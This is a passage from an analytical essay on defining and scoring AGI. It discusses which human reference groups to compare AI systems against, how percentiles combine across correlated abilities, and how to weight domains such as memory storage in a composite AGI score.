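These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because each ability can be common among well-educated adults even if very few of them have the whole set. Many can do calculus and many can judge rhythm well, but fewer can do both, and fewer still are likely to do well on all 47 parts of the AGI Score.

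Some of the cut-offs alone would keep most people from scoring 100%. Full marks for induction require a result at or above the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices. By definition, about 90% of the people used to set the percentiles fall below that level, so they would score below 100% overall however well they did on everything else. The cut-off for speed is lower, at the level of the average well-educated adult, but roughly half of such adults are slower than average on any given one of the ten speed tasks.

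A score of 100% therefore describes an unusually versatile person. A typical graduate would score below 100%, though it is hard to say how far below without testing a sample of graduates, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it has 57% of a typical graduate's abilities.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, compare systems only with people who have the relevant skill. Their standard for writing English, for example, comes from adults who are literate and fluent in English. They define five levels of performance:

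| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system can reach a level on one narrow task or in general. Deep Blue, the chess computer, is an Exceptional Narrow AI. A Competent AGI must reach level 2 on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of measures, still uses these levels. It also reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider "narrow" and "general" too few categories and propose five degrees of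 generality instead.

Comparing a system only with skilled people matters a lot for rare skills and little for skills that nearly everyone has. Suppose that 20% of adults can read music, and that a system reads it as well as the median person in that group. The system does better than the 80% who can't read music and half of the remaining 20%, so it is at the 90th percentile of all adults but the 50th percentile of those who can read music. For recognising everyday objects, which nearly everyone can do, the two percentiles are nearly the same.

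Deciding who counts as skilled is difficult. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But their own rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw, and beating most of the general public is much easier than reaching the 90th percentile of illustrators.

No individual meets a skilled standard across all fields. A good tax accountant is unlikely to also be a competent translator, radiologist and composer. Morris and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring success on most tasks rather than all. They decline to name a percentage but expect it to be very high.

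### Adults with a secondary education

In Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a broader group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to finishing high school in the United States). They want to capture the full range of human ability, but also to predict how systems will perform in real situations, which often require knowledge people gain through schooling. They would calculate each percentile in a system's profile from this sample.

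Having finished school is the clearest of the standards based on education, because a researcher can check it. But comparing a system only with adults who finished school changes its ranking more for some abilities than for others. Suppose a system outperforms 70% of all adults at both algebra and recognising faces, and 40 in every 100 adults didn't finish school. If the system beats all of those 40 at algebra, removing them leaves it ahead of 30 of the remaining 60, or 50%. If schooling makes no difference to recognising faces, the system stays at 70% there. The ranking also depends on which countries are included, because the share of adults who finished school varies a great deal between countries.

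### How many people are above the median in everything

Burnell and colleagues interpret a hypothetical system that scores above the median in all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the human sample. Whether that is right depends on how human abilities combine.

By definition, half of the sample is above the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, the share above the median in all of them would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But human abilities correlate. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5. A one-factor model produces these correlations:

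x_i = √0.5 × g + √0.5 × u_i

Here x_i is a person's score on faculty i, g is the general factor and u_i is the part specific to that faculty. The person's g and ten values of u_i are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, centred on zero. The person is above the median in faculty i when g + u_i is positive, or equivalently when g is greater than −u_i. Because the curve is symmetrical, −u_i is also a draw from it. The person is therefore above the median in all ten faculties only if g is the largest of eleven draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is 1 in 11.

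A general formula gives the same result. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant Probabilities and the Attainment of Maxima on a Vertex*, attribute it to the statistician G. P. Steck. For n faculties that all correlate at ρ (rho), the share of people above the median in all of them is:

f(n, ρ) = E[Φ(Z √(ρ / (1 − ρ)))ⁿ]

Z is a draw from the standard bell curve, Φ is the share of the curve below a given value, and E means the average over all draws. When ρ is 0.5, the square root is 1, and Φ(Z) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of its nth power is then 1/(n + 1), which is 1/11 for ten faculties.

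A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, if a little low. Bryan and Mayer (2020) combined 60 articles and found that broad abilities correlate at 0.52 to 0.66 on average, depending on the statistical model. At those levels, about 10% to 15% of people would be above the median in all ten. Nobody has measured the correlations between DeepMind's faculties. They may be lower in a sample that leaves out people with little schooling, because a narrower range of ability usually weakens correlations.

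The same model helps to interpret DeepMind's hypothetical system. Take one that is only just above the median in every faculty:

- About 1 in 11 people are better than it at everything.
- About 1 in 11 are worse than it at everything.
- The other 9 in 11 are better at some things and worse at others.

The system matches half the sample in each faculty taken separately, and its average score would be higher than about half of people's averages. But it matches only about a tenth of people in every faculty at once. People who score above the median in every faculty are also much rarer than "at least 50%" suggests.

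Burnell and colleagues have better support for their claim that a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties can match almost anyone in the sample. At most 1% of people beat such a system in each faculty, so at most 10% beat it in any of them, and it matches at least 90% of people in all ten. Very few people could do the same, since only about 1 in 600 would reach even the 90th percentile in all ten if the correlations between faculties were 0.5.

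In this model, a person is equally likely to be above the median in any number of the ten faculties, from none to all ten. So 1 in 11 people would pass if the standard required all ten, 2 in 11 if it required at least nine, and 5 in 11 if it required at least six. The share of tasks a general system must pass, which Morris and colleagues leave open, therefore largely determines how many people would count as generally intelligent.

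### The whole world as the reference group

Romero and colleagues use everyone alive as the reference group. They start from the ADeLe scales, which rate how demanding a question is, and try to link each level to the share of the world's population that could answer correctly. If that share is p, the question's level is:

L = −log_B(p)

The base B is the factor by which the share of people who succeed shrinks from one level to the next. With a base of 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3.

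This scale spreads out the top of the range, which percentiles compress. A system that progresses from questions that half of people can answer to questions that 10% can answer gains 40 percentile points but only 0.7 of a level. Progressing from questions that 1% can answer to questions that 0.1% can answer adds less than one percentile point but a whole level. Averaging levels would therefore reward exceptional strengths far more than averaging percentiles would, even with the same people as the standard.

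No test has been given to a representative sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues combined five sources of text-only questions:

| Source | Who took it |
|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-old school pupils in 57 countries |
| TIMSS | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14, in dozens of countries |
| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Mostly students; in the original sample of nearly 97,000, about 75% were in the US |
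| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, mostly middle-aged or older, with two minutes for 13 questions |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK |

They then used language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. For example, one PISA question gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his steps, and pupils must calculate his walking speed. Only 19% of the pupils got it right. The language model receives the question, the answer, this percentage and a description of the pupils. It has to allow for differences in age, education and health, and for what people forget after leaving school. If it estimates that 10% of the world's population would succeed, the question moves from level 0.72 to level 1.

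Romero and colleagues couldn't check these estimates directly because nobody knows the true worldwide figures. Instead, they gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as younger test-takers or a single country, and asked them to predict the result for the full sample. On ICAR, the predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when assuming that the full sample would do as well as the subgroup.

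The five models barely helped on TIMSS, where countries differ more. Their average errors ranged from 12.1 to 16.4 points, and only two models beat the 12.9-point error from simply reusing the subgroup's result. All five were worse at putting questions in order of difficulty. The correlation between predicted and actual results was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Estimating the world's results from a few samples requires more extrapolation than either of these checks, and it depends most on the countries where the method did worst.

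Errors of this size matter most for hard questions. If 5% of people can answer a question but the model estimates 17%, the level drops from 1.3 to 0.8.

Romero and colleagues also found that one base doesn't suit every scale. From the estimates, they calculated a base of about 17 for attention, 5.1 for knowledge, 1.7 for quantitative reasoning and 1.6 for comprehension. Going up two levels therefore divides the share of people who succeed by about 300 in attention but by only 2.6 in comprehension. If a grader converted both scales to a common base of 10, a level of attention would count about six times as much as a level of comprehension. This is the same effect as in the calculus example, even though the nominal weights haven't changed.

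The adjustment affects the finding that current AI compares best with people on knowledge. That finding is plausible, because a language model is trained on far more text than any person has read, but it depends partly on the bases. From level 1 to level 4, the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of about 130 for knowledge but only about 5 for quantitative reasoning, so a model at level 4 on both would look much more exceptional for its knowledge. Some of the bases are poorly supported. On the social cognition scale, harder levels even appeared easier, probably because there were too few difficult questions. The base for spatial reasoning comes entirely from questions without pictures.

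The world's population is an easy standard to beat in some respects because, as Romero and colleagues point out, it includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. They intend it as a unit of measurement rather than a pass mark, and compare it to the metre, whose origin matters little once everyone uses it. The same unit can measure schoolchildren, experts and machines. Anyone defining AGI would still have to decide which level is high enough.

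### Definitions that most people would fail

Most people would not qualify as generally intelligent by most of these standards. Some researchers think this shows the standards are wrong.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Chen told Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, that people often expect an AGI to know everything and solve every problem, which no individual can do. He thinks they are confusing general intelligence with superintelligence. The comment sets out three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: holding an adequate conversation, achievements such as winning olympiad medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and making revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues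 think that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that nobody should require the third, since few people reach it.

After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, a co-author of the AGI Score, replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. In September 2026, the consultancy Forrester agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing. But it objected that Marcus had since turned to ten requirements from a bet, and that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI.

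Todd takes the opposite view. Employers don't hire people at random, so outperforming a randomly chosen person is not very interesting. He argues that AGI is important because it could work independently across nearly everything people do, and so might transform the economy or speed up science. A system that matched the average person at radiology would be useless in a hospital. Todd also worries that calling current systems AGI will lead people to underestimate how much more disruptive later ones could be.

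The two sides are partly answering different questions. A test that most people fail is a poor way to judge whether a system has the kind of general intelligence that people have. But if the question is whether AI could do most of the work in an economy, the standard should be the people who currently do that work, even though no individual could do all of it. A definition that serves this second purpose shouldn't call its threshold "human-level" without explaining that it means many humans put together.

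Chen and colleagues' argument from fairness is weaker. They write that "we credit individual people with general intelligence on the basis of much weaker evidence", in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. This is true, but there is good reason for it, because one ability predicts the others better in people than in machines. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point in the Daily Nous discussion, arguing that knowing an answer came from an unaided human brain is itself relevant evidence. It is therefore reasonable to require more evidence of ability from a machine than from a person, without requiring more ability.

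Another philosopher, Daniel Story, noticed a tension in the definition. Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They later reject the requirement that it have a body as biased towards humans, although their own starting point is also based on humans. Any definition based on human performance has this problem to some extent, because it must decide which human limitations and strengths count.

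One practical remedy would be to publish each definition with the share of people who meet it. Researchers could measure that share by giving the whole battery to a representative sample. Readers would then know whether one person in two, one in eleven or nobody meets the "human-level" standard.

### The quality of human comparisons

That would require better data than most AI evaluations have. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines, the human results that researchers compare AI with. According to Romero and colleagues' summary of the review, common faults were small samples, participants chosen because they were easiest to recruit, people and models answering different questions, and no estimate of uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues similarly criticise earlier measures of progress toward AGI, including the AGI Score, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

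Small samples make percentiles imprecise. If a system's true position is the 50th percentile, the standard error of its measured percentile is 50/√n points, where n is the number of people tested. With eleven people, as in the NeuroCognition benchmark, the standard error is 15 points, so the measured percentile could easily fall anywhere from the 20th to the 80th. With 100 people it is 5 points, and with 1,000 it is 1.6.

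Testing ten faculties creates more chances for error than testing one. Suppose a system outperforms 55% of adults in every faculty. If it is compared with a sample of 100 people, it has roughly a 15% chance of appearing below the median in any one faculty. If the errors were independent, it would have about an 80% chance of appearing below the median in at least one of the ten, and a grader would wrongly report a weakness. The risk is somewhat lower if the same people take all the tests, because the errors then tend to be correlated. With 1,000 people, the risk of wrongly reporting any weakness falls below 1%.

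A large sample can still be unrepresentative. ICAR's original sample of nearly 97,000 would give very precise percentiles, but they would mainly describe students in the United States.

A human standard also depends on the conditions under which people are tested. One reader of Todd's essay objected to all definitions based on human ability, because an expert with pencil and paper is far better at mathematics than one without, and better still with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and systems the same instructions, answer format and tools. Morris and colleagues think the right choice of tools depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety technology, because that is the realistic alternative. Time limits also affect the comparison. Someone who fails a UK Biobank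 question may simply have run out of time, in which case a model that answers it correctly has outperformed them mostly because of the time limit.

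## Equal weights, g-loadings and predictive weights

After choosing the domains and a human standard, graders still have to decide how much each domain counts towards the total. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each domain 10% to reward breadth. Others would give more weight to abilities with high loadings on g, or use the weights that best predict success at some real task.

### Arguments for equal weights

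Equal weights seem fair if nobody has evidence that one domain matters more than another. Suppose someone is sure that the ten weights should differ but has no idea which domain should get which weight. Across all possible assignments of the weights, each domain's average weight is 10%, so the average total equals the equally weighted total. For GPT-5 that is 57%, whatever the ten weights are. This argument no longer holds once there is evidence about which domains matter more.

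Equal weights are also transparent. Anyone can check the sum, and a company can't adjust the weights to favour its own product. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a study of indices such as university league tables, notes that weights from a statistical procedure are hard to interpret and explain. One index of countries' market regulation switched from such weights to a simpler method partly for transparency.

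Equal weights can also settle a dispute. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes describes how Denver chose a new police bullet. Policymakers cared about stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders, but couldn't agree on the weights, so two researchers suggested weighting the three equally. The city council and the other parties accepted the bullet that scored highest. But experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so two-thirds of the weight went to nearly a single criterion.

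Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights amount to a strong claim that all abilities matter equally, so they aren't neutral. Reynolds would still publish the equally weighted score as a baseline.

### Why simple weights often predict well

There is also evidence that equal weights work. Dawes compared them with weights fitted by regression, which finds the weights that best predict an outcome in a set of data. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes. For the fitted weights, the correlation is for people whose data weren't used in the fitting.

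| Outcome | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better in the two smaller datasets. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes estimates that a sample needs as many as 15 to 20 people per predictor before fitted weights beat equal ones. The psychiatric data had 78 people per predictor, compared with nine in the data on grades. Even random weights, with only the direction of each predictor chosen sensibly, averaged correlations of 0.30, 0.51 and 0.39.

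Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, offers a proof that equal weights lose little predictive accuracy even when the best weights are known. The proof assumes that the predictors are uncorrelated and that the best weight for each, on a standardized scale, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Using 0.5 for all of them then reduces the variance explained by an average of 0.5²/12 = 1/48, or about 2%, per predictor. Wainer gives half this figure, 1/96, because the proof leaves out a factor of two.

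The theorem can't apply to ten uncorrelated domains. Under its assumptions each predictor explains about 27% of the variance on average, so four together would explain more than 100%.

Correlated predictors provide a more general reason. Both Wainer and Dawes cite a 1938 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks: with enough positively correlated predictors, almost any positive weights give nearly the same predictions. Dawes illustrates the idea with two totals, X + 2Y and 2X + Y. If X and Y have the same variance and correlate at ρ, the two totals correlate at:

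(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

When X and Y have a strong positive correlation, doubling the weight of X produces almost the same ranking as doubling the weight of Y. When their correlation is −0.8, the two rankings are uncorrelated, and below −0.8 they are negatively correlated.

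### Whether AI abilities rise together

Scores on ordinary AI benchmarks mostly rise together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation was 0.73. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), correlations among eight benchmarks ranged from 0.42 to 0.96 and averaged 0.82, although a pair of benchmarks could be included with results from as few as five models. The same paper reports a correlation of just 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of knowledge.

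Correlations are less consistently positive when tests cover a wider range of behaviour. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests twelve cognitive functions, and the correlations between them range from −0.70 to 0.91. Three of the twelve correlate negatively with most of the others. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds strong positive correlations between benchmarks of the same kind, but weak or negative ones between capability and safety. The correlations with safety matter less here because the AGI Score has no safety domain.

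The high correlations also depend on comparing a wide range of models. A large new model usually beats a small old one at everything, which raises every correlation. Among models of similar overall ability, strength in one area may go with weakness in another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis in which Burnham found such a pattern beyond the main factor. Strong coding went with poor vision and mathematics, and heTerm named this "Claudiness" because it is common in Claude models. *BenchScope* (2026), which covers 22 benchmarks and more than 8,400 models, also reports negative correlations that appear only under certain conditions.

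None of these studies measured the ten domains of the AGI Score. Knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning probably correlate positively in language models, but there is much less reason to expect this of hearing or memory storage. Speed may even correlate negatively with reasoning, since a model that thinks for longer tends to reason better but answer more slowly. The evidence that weights hardly matter therefore applies to only part of the AGI Score.

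### Nominal and effective weight

A domain's nominal weight is the number in the formula, such as 10%. It works like an exchange rate: under equal weights, a system can make up for losing 20 percentage points in one domain by gaining 20 in any other. It doesn't show how much the domain contributes to the differences between systems' totals. Psychologists measure that with the effective weight, which Paruolo and colleagues trace to work by Stanley and Wang in 1968:

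e_i = w_i × cov(s_i, C) / var(C)

Here w_i is the nominal weight of domain i, s_i is a system's score in that domain, and C is its total score. The variance var(C) measures how much totals differ between systems, and the covariance cov(s_i, C) measures how far the domain score and the total rise and fall together. The effective weights add to 100%.

Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates academics on publications, teaching and administrative work, worth a third each. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, the effective weights are 78% for publications and 11% for each of the others. The effective weights can still differ when all three variances are equal. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, for example, they have effective weights of 39% each and publications only 23%, because two scores that move together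 have more influence on the total.

When there are only two systems, a domain's effective weight is just its share of the difference between their totals. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 by 30 points, so the seven points from reasoning give that domain an effective weight of 7/30, or 23%. The other domains work out as follows:

- Mathematics and auditory processing: 20% each.
- Reading and writing, and visual processing: 13% each.
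- Working memory: 7%.
- General knowledge: 3%.
- Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed: 0%.

Three domains with a combined nominal weight of 30% thus had no influence on the gap between the two models, though they still matter a great deal to how far each model is from 100%. Effective weights depend on which systems are being compared. If GPT-5's successor learned to store memories but was otherwise the same as GPT-5, memory storage would have an effective weight of 100% in a comparison of the two models.

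An effective weight can also be negative. If the systems with the highest totals tended to be the slowest, speed would narrow the differences between totals. Paruolo and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that is never negative, the average amount by which the variance of the total would shrink if one variable were fixed.

A common way to equalize the domains' influence is to standardize their scores by dividing each domain's scores by their standard deviation. Dawes considers this essential before adding quantities on unrelated scales, such as exam marks and grade averages. The AGI Score's domains already share a scale based on a human standard. Standardizing them would be a mistake, because 100% would no longer mean matching a well-educated adult, and every total would change when a new model joined the comparison. Memory storage couldn't be standardized at all while every system scores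 zero, because its standard deviation would also be zero.

Choosing different nominal weights doesn't always help either. Paruolo and colleagues examined six indices, including two versions of the United Nations' Human Development Index. In most cases, because of correlations between the parts, no set of positive weights could give each part its intended importance.

### How far new weights can move a score

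The evidence from Wainer and Dawes is about correlations, which don't reflect the level of the scores. If new weights added seven points to every system's total, the old and new totals would correlate perfectly. Dawes defends using correlations by arguing that most decisions are comparative, such as which students to admit. But the AGI Score is supposed to measure how far a system is from a fixed standard, so a seven-point change matters even if the ranking stays the same.

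For a single system with n domain scores, the change from equal weights is:

Change = Σ w_i s_i − Σ s_i / n = Σ (w_i − 1/n) s_i

The symbol Σ means the sum over all the domains. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the differences w_i − 1/n add up to zero. Subtracting the system's average score, s̄, from every domain score therefore leaves the sum unchanged:

Change = Σ (w_i − 1/n)(s_i − s̄)

A domain adds to the total if its weight and the system's score on it are both above average or both below average. If a system has the same score in every domain, s_i − s̄ is zero for each one and the weights do not affect the total.

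A standard result in algebra, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, limits the size of the change in either direction:

|Change| ≤ √(Σ (w_i − 1/n)²) × √(Σ (s_i − s̄)²)

The first square root is the distance between the two sets of weights, and the second is the spread of the system's profile. Weights matter most for a jagged profile such as GPT-5's, which has domain scores from 0% to 100% and a spread of 99 points on this measure. GPT-4's spread is 85 points.

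Even moderate disagreement about the weights can change the total a lot. If each domain could be worth anything from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total could be anywhere from 43.5% to 70.5%, and GPT-4's from 15.5% to 38.5%. However, no weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. The weights also don't affect what counts as an AGI, as long as they are all positive, because only a system with full marks in every domain scores 100%.

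### Reynolds's centrality prior

Reynolds, writing in the same month as Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that a domain should count for more if it is central to intelligence. A domain can be central in three ways: other abilities can build on it, as knowledge builds on memory storage; damage to it can harm performance in many other domains; or improving it can make the whole system more stable.

The ideal evidence would come from weakening one ability at a time and observing what happens to the rest. Nobody can ethically do this to people, and it is difficult with AI systems whose inner workings are secret. Reynolds therefore proposes a "centrality prior", a provisional set of weights that researchers would revise as evidence comes in:

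w_i = λ g̃_i + μ s̃_i, where λ + μ = 1

Here g̃_i is the domain's loading on g in people, divided by the sum of all ten loadings. The second term, s̃_i, is a judgment of how much other abilities depend on this one, scaled the same way, and is unrelated to the domain score s_i. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. Reynolds would vary it from 0.6 to 0.9, so that the human loadings always count for more than the judgment, and report the resulting range of totals.

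Suppose memory storage has 7% of the total loadings and a researcher gives it 25% of the total for dependence. With λ at 0.8, its weight is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 25% = 10.6%. Over the full range of λ, the weight varies from 8.8% to 14.2%.

Reynolds also gives ten example weights, chosen to reflect typical human loadings and dependencies between abilities, and stresses that other researchers could defend different ones. The table applies Reynolds's weights to the published domain scores.

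| Domain | Reynolds's weight | Points for GPT-4 | Points for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 14% | 0 | 9.8 |
| General knowledge | 13% | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Mathematics | 13% | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| Reading and writing | 12% | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Working memory | 12% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Visual processing | 8% | 0 | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 8% | 0 | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 7% | 0 | 0 |
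| Long-term memory retrieval | 7% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Speed | 6% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **29.8** | **63.9** |

GPT-5's total rises by 6.9 points, from 57% to 63.9%, and GPT-4's by 2.8 points, from 27% to 29.8%. The inequality allows changes of up to 9.1 points for GPT-5 and 7.8 for GPT-4. GPT-5 comes closer to its limit because the heavily weighted domains are mostly ones where it scores well. If someone assigned the same ten weights to the domains at random, GPT-5's total would average 57%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

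Reynolds suggests that a difference of more than 10 points from the equally weighted score reveals a jagged profile for which the weights matter, while a difference of 5 points or less means that equal weights were essentially harmless. GPT-5's difference falls between these thresholds. GPT-4's is 5 points or less, even though its profile is nearly as jagged as GPT-5's, because its scores correlate less with the new weights.

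The 10-point threshold is also very hard to reach with these weights. The largest possible difference is 14 points, which requires a system to score full marks in the five heaviest domains and zero in the other five.

### The weight of memory storage

Reynolds's main example against equal weights is a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. He argues that a slow system can still learn over time, but one that can't retain anything new lacks something "constitutive" of general intelligence. Yet his example weights give memory storage only 7%, less than equal weights do.

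The two failures score almost the same under these weights. A system with 90% on speed and zero on storage earns 5.4 points from the two domains, and one with those scores reversed earns 6.3. A system with zero on storage and full marks in every other domain would score 93% with Reynolds's weights, compared with 90% with equal weights.

GPT-5 gains 6.9 points in the same way, and the reduced weight on memory storage accounts for 1.7 of them, more than any other domain. For its total to stay at 57%, storage would need a weight of about 17%, with the other nine weights reduced in proportion.

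The low weight partly results from dividing memory in two. Storage and retrieval together get 14%, the same as reasoning, but they get 20% in the AGI Score.

Human loadings reflect differences between people. Nearly everyone can store new memories, so the loadings can't show whether a mind could function without that ability. Reynolds acknowledges that loadings are only a substitute for experiments that weaken one ability at a time. The formula's judgment term could correct for this, but since λ is at least 0.6, it determines at most 40% of the weight.

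Reynolds tests retention separately, by checking whether abilities persist across sessions. These tests would identify a system that forgets between sessions, but they don't justify a main score that rises when storage is missing. Someone who believes storage is essential should give it more weight directly or not let other abilities compensate for its absence.

### Weights from predicting an outcome

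School examiners have long had to weight different tests. *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores* (He, 2009), a review for England's exam regulator, describes three explicit methods: giving more weight to harder questions, to more reliable tests, or to tests that predict some outcome.

A reliable test gives similar results when someone retakes it. Weighting by reliability makes the total more precise, but the gain can be small. In He's simulation of two tests taken by 2,000 people, the total had a reliability of 0.93 with equal weights and 0.92 with 90% of the weight on the more reliable test. Reliability also doesn't measure how much an ability matters, so a quick reaction-time test could be very precise without justifying a large share of an AGI score.

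Prediction offers a better reason for unequal weights. If an evaluator knows how many systems did in each domain and how well they later did at some task, regression gives the weights that predict the task best:

w ∝ R⁻¹ r

Here r is the list of each domain's correlation with the outcome, and R is the table of correlations between the domains. The weights apply to standardized scores, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying by R⁻¹, the inverse of R, corrects for overlap, so that each domain's weight reflects only what it adds to the prediction from the other domains.

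With two domains that correlate at ρ, the formula reduces to:

w_1 ∝ r_1 − ρ r_2 and w_2 ∝ r_2 − ρ r_1

Suppose that reasoning correlates with the outcome at 0.6, mathematics at 0.5, and the two with each other at 0.8. The predictive weights are then proportional to 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 for reasoning and 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.02 for mathematics, or about 91% and 9% of the total. Mathematics on its own predicts the outcome nearly as well as reasoning does, but it adds very little once reasoning is known.

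These weights are sensitive to small changes in the correlations. If the correlation for mathematics were 0.45 instead of 0.50, its weight would be negative, and a system would lose points by getting better at mathematics. With results from 20 systems, the standard error of a correlation of 0.5 is about 0.17, so the evaluator couldn't tell 0.45 from 0.50. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take more than 200 systems.

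The best-fitting weights in this example also predict the outcome only slightly better than equal weights, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.58. But the choice of weights can greatly change a jagged system's score. If both domains have the same spread, a system with 90% in reasoning and 30% in mathematics scores 60% with equal weights and about 85% with the best-fitting ones.

An evaluator also has to choose which outcome to predict. Reynolds suggests performance after deployment, users' satisfaction or success at long tasks. Professional work is another candidate. *One Capability or Many?* mentions researchers who tested whether benchmarks for particular occupations are better than general benchmarks at predicting scores on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work tasks. In most comparisons the occupational benchmarks predicted the scores at least as well, but the researchers had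 data on only ten models.

Predictive weights would depend on the outcome chosen. Predicting success in a call centre would put more weight on hearing and speed, while predicting success in mathematical research would put more on reasoning. Using economic outcomes would also change the purpose of the AGI Score, which isn't meant to predict automation. Weights fitted to job performance would be better suited to forecasting how useful AI will be at work than to defining general intelligence.

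Nobody yet has the data to fit such weights. By Dawes's rule of thumb, ten domains would require as many as 150 to 200 graded systems, but Hendrycks and colleagues have published domain scores for only two. Many systems are versions of the same model, so 200 of them would provide less information than 200 unrelated people. Nobody has yet proven that the ten faculties listed by Burnell and colleagues are linked to real-world performance, either.

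Reynolds's approach would need less data. Once experiments show which abilities make a system more stable, he would add that evidence to the formula as a third term and choose the balance between the three terms that best predicts performance after deployment. This means fitting two independent numbers instead of ten weights, so 30 to 40 systems might be enough by the same rule.

Dawes also considers cases where nobody can measure the outcome, such as when a university wants to admit students who will have fulfilling careers decades later. Adding up the desirable qualities with equal weights is still reasonable in these cases, if it is clear what those qualities are. This is probably the best argument for equal weights in an AGI score today, though it supports using them to rank systems more than it supports any particular percentage.

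Even with many more systems, regression couldn't estimate a weight for memory storage while every system scores zero on it. Researchers would first need some systems that can store new memories and some that can't.

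## Weights derived from factor analyses of language models

Loadings from human tests describe how people differ, so loadings from AI systems might suit an AGI score better. Thousands of language models have public scores on the same benchmarks, and researchers have run factor analyses on such scores since 2023. Converting the results into weights takes little arithmetic, but the weights depend heavily on which models and tests the analysis includes.

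### From scores to weights

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, and then decides how many factors to keep. Many researchers make this decision using parallel analysis, which John Horn (the Horn in Cattell–Horn–Carroll) proposed in 1965.

Parallel analysis compares the factors in the real data with factors that arise by chance. A factor with an eigenvalue of 3 accounts for as much variance as three benchmarks. The analyst fills many tables of the same shape with random numbers and keeps only the real factors whose eigenvalues exceed about 95% of the random ones. With 156 models and ten benchmarks, the largest random factor typically has an eigenvalue of about 1.5. With 29 models and 27 tests, it is about 3.5, so a small sample can reveal only large factors.

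If one factor is left, every benchmark has a loading on it, λ_i. The simplest weights are proportional to the loadings:

w_i = λ_i / Σ λ_j

Another formula gives the most precise estimate of the factor:

w_i ∝ λ_i / (1 − λ_i²)

The formula above follows from the one-factor model, x_i = λ_i g + e_i, where the variance of e_i is 1 − λ_i². Dividing a model's score by λ_i gives an estimate of g with an error variance of (1 − λ_i²) / λ_i². The average of these estimates is most precise when each is weighted by one over its error variance. The weight on each score is therefore λ_i² / (1 − λ_i²) × 1/λ_i, which simplifies to λ_i / (1 − λ_i²).

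### A worked example with ten benchmarks

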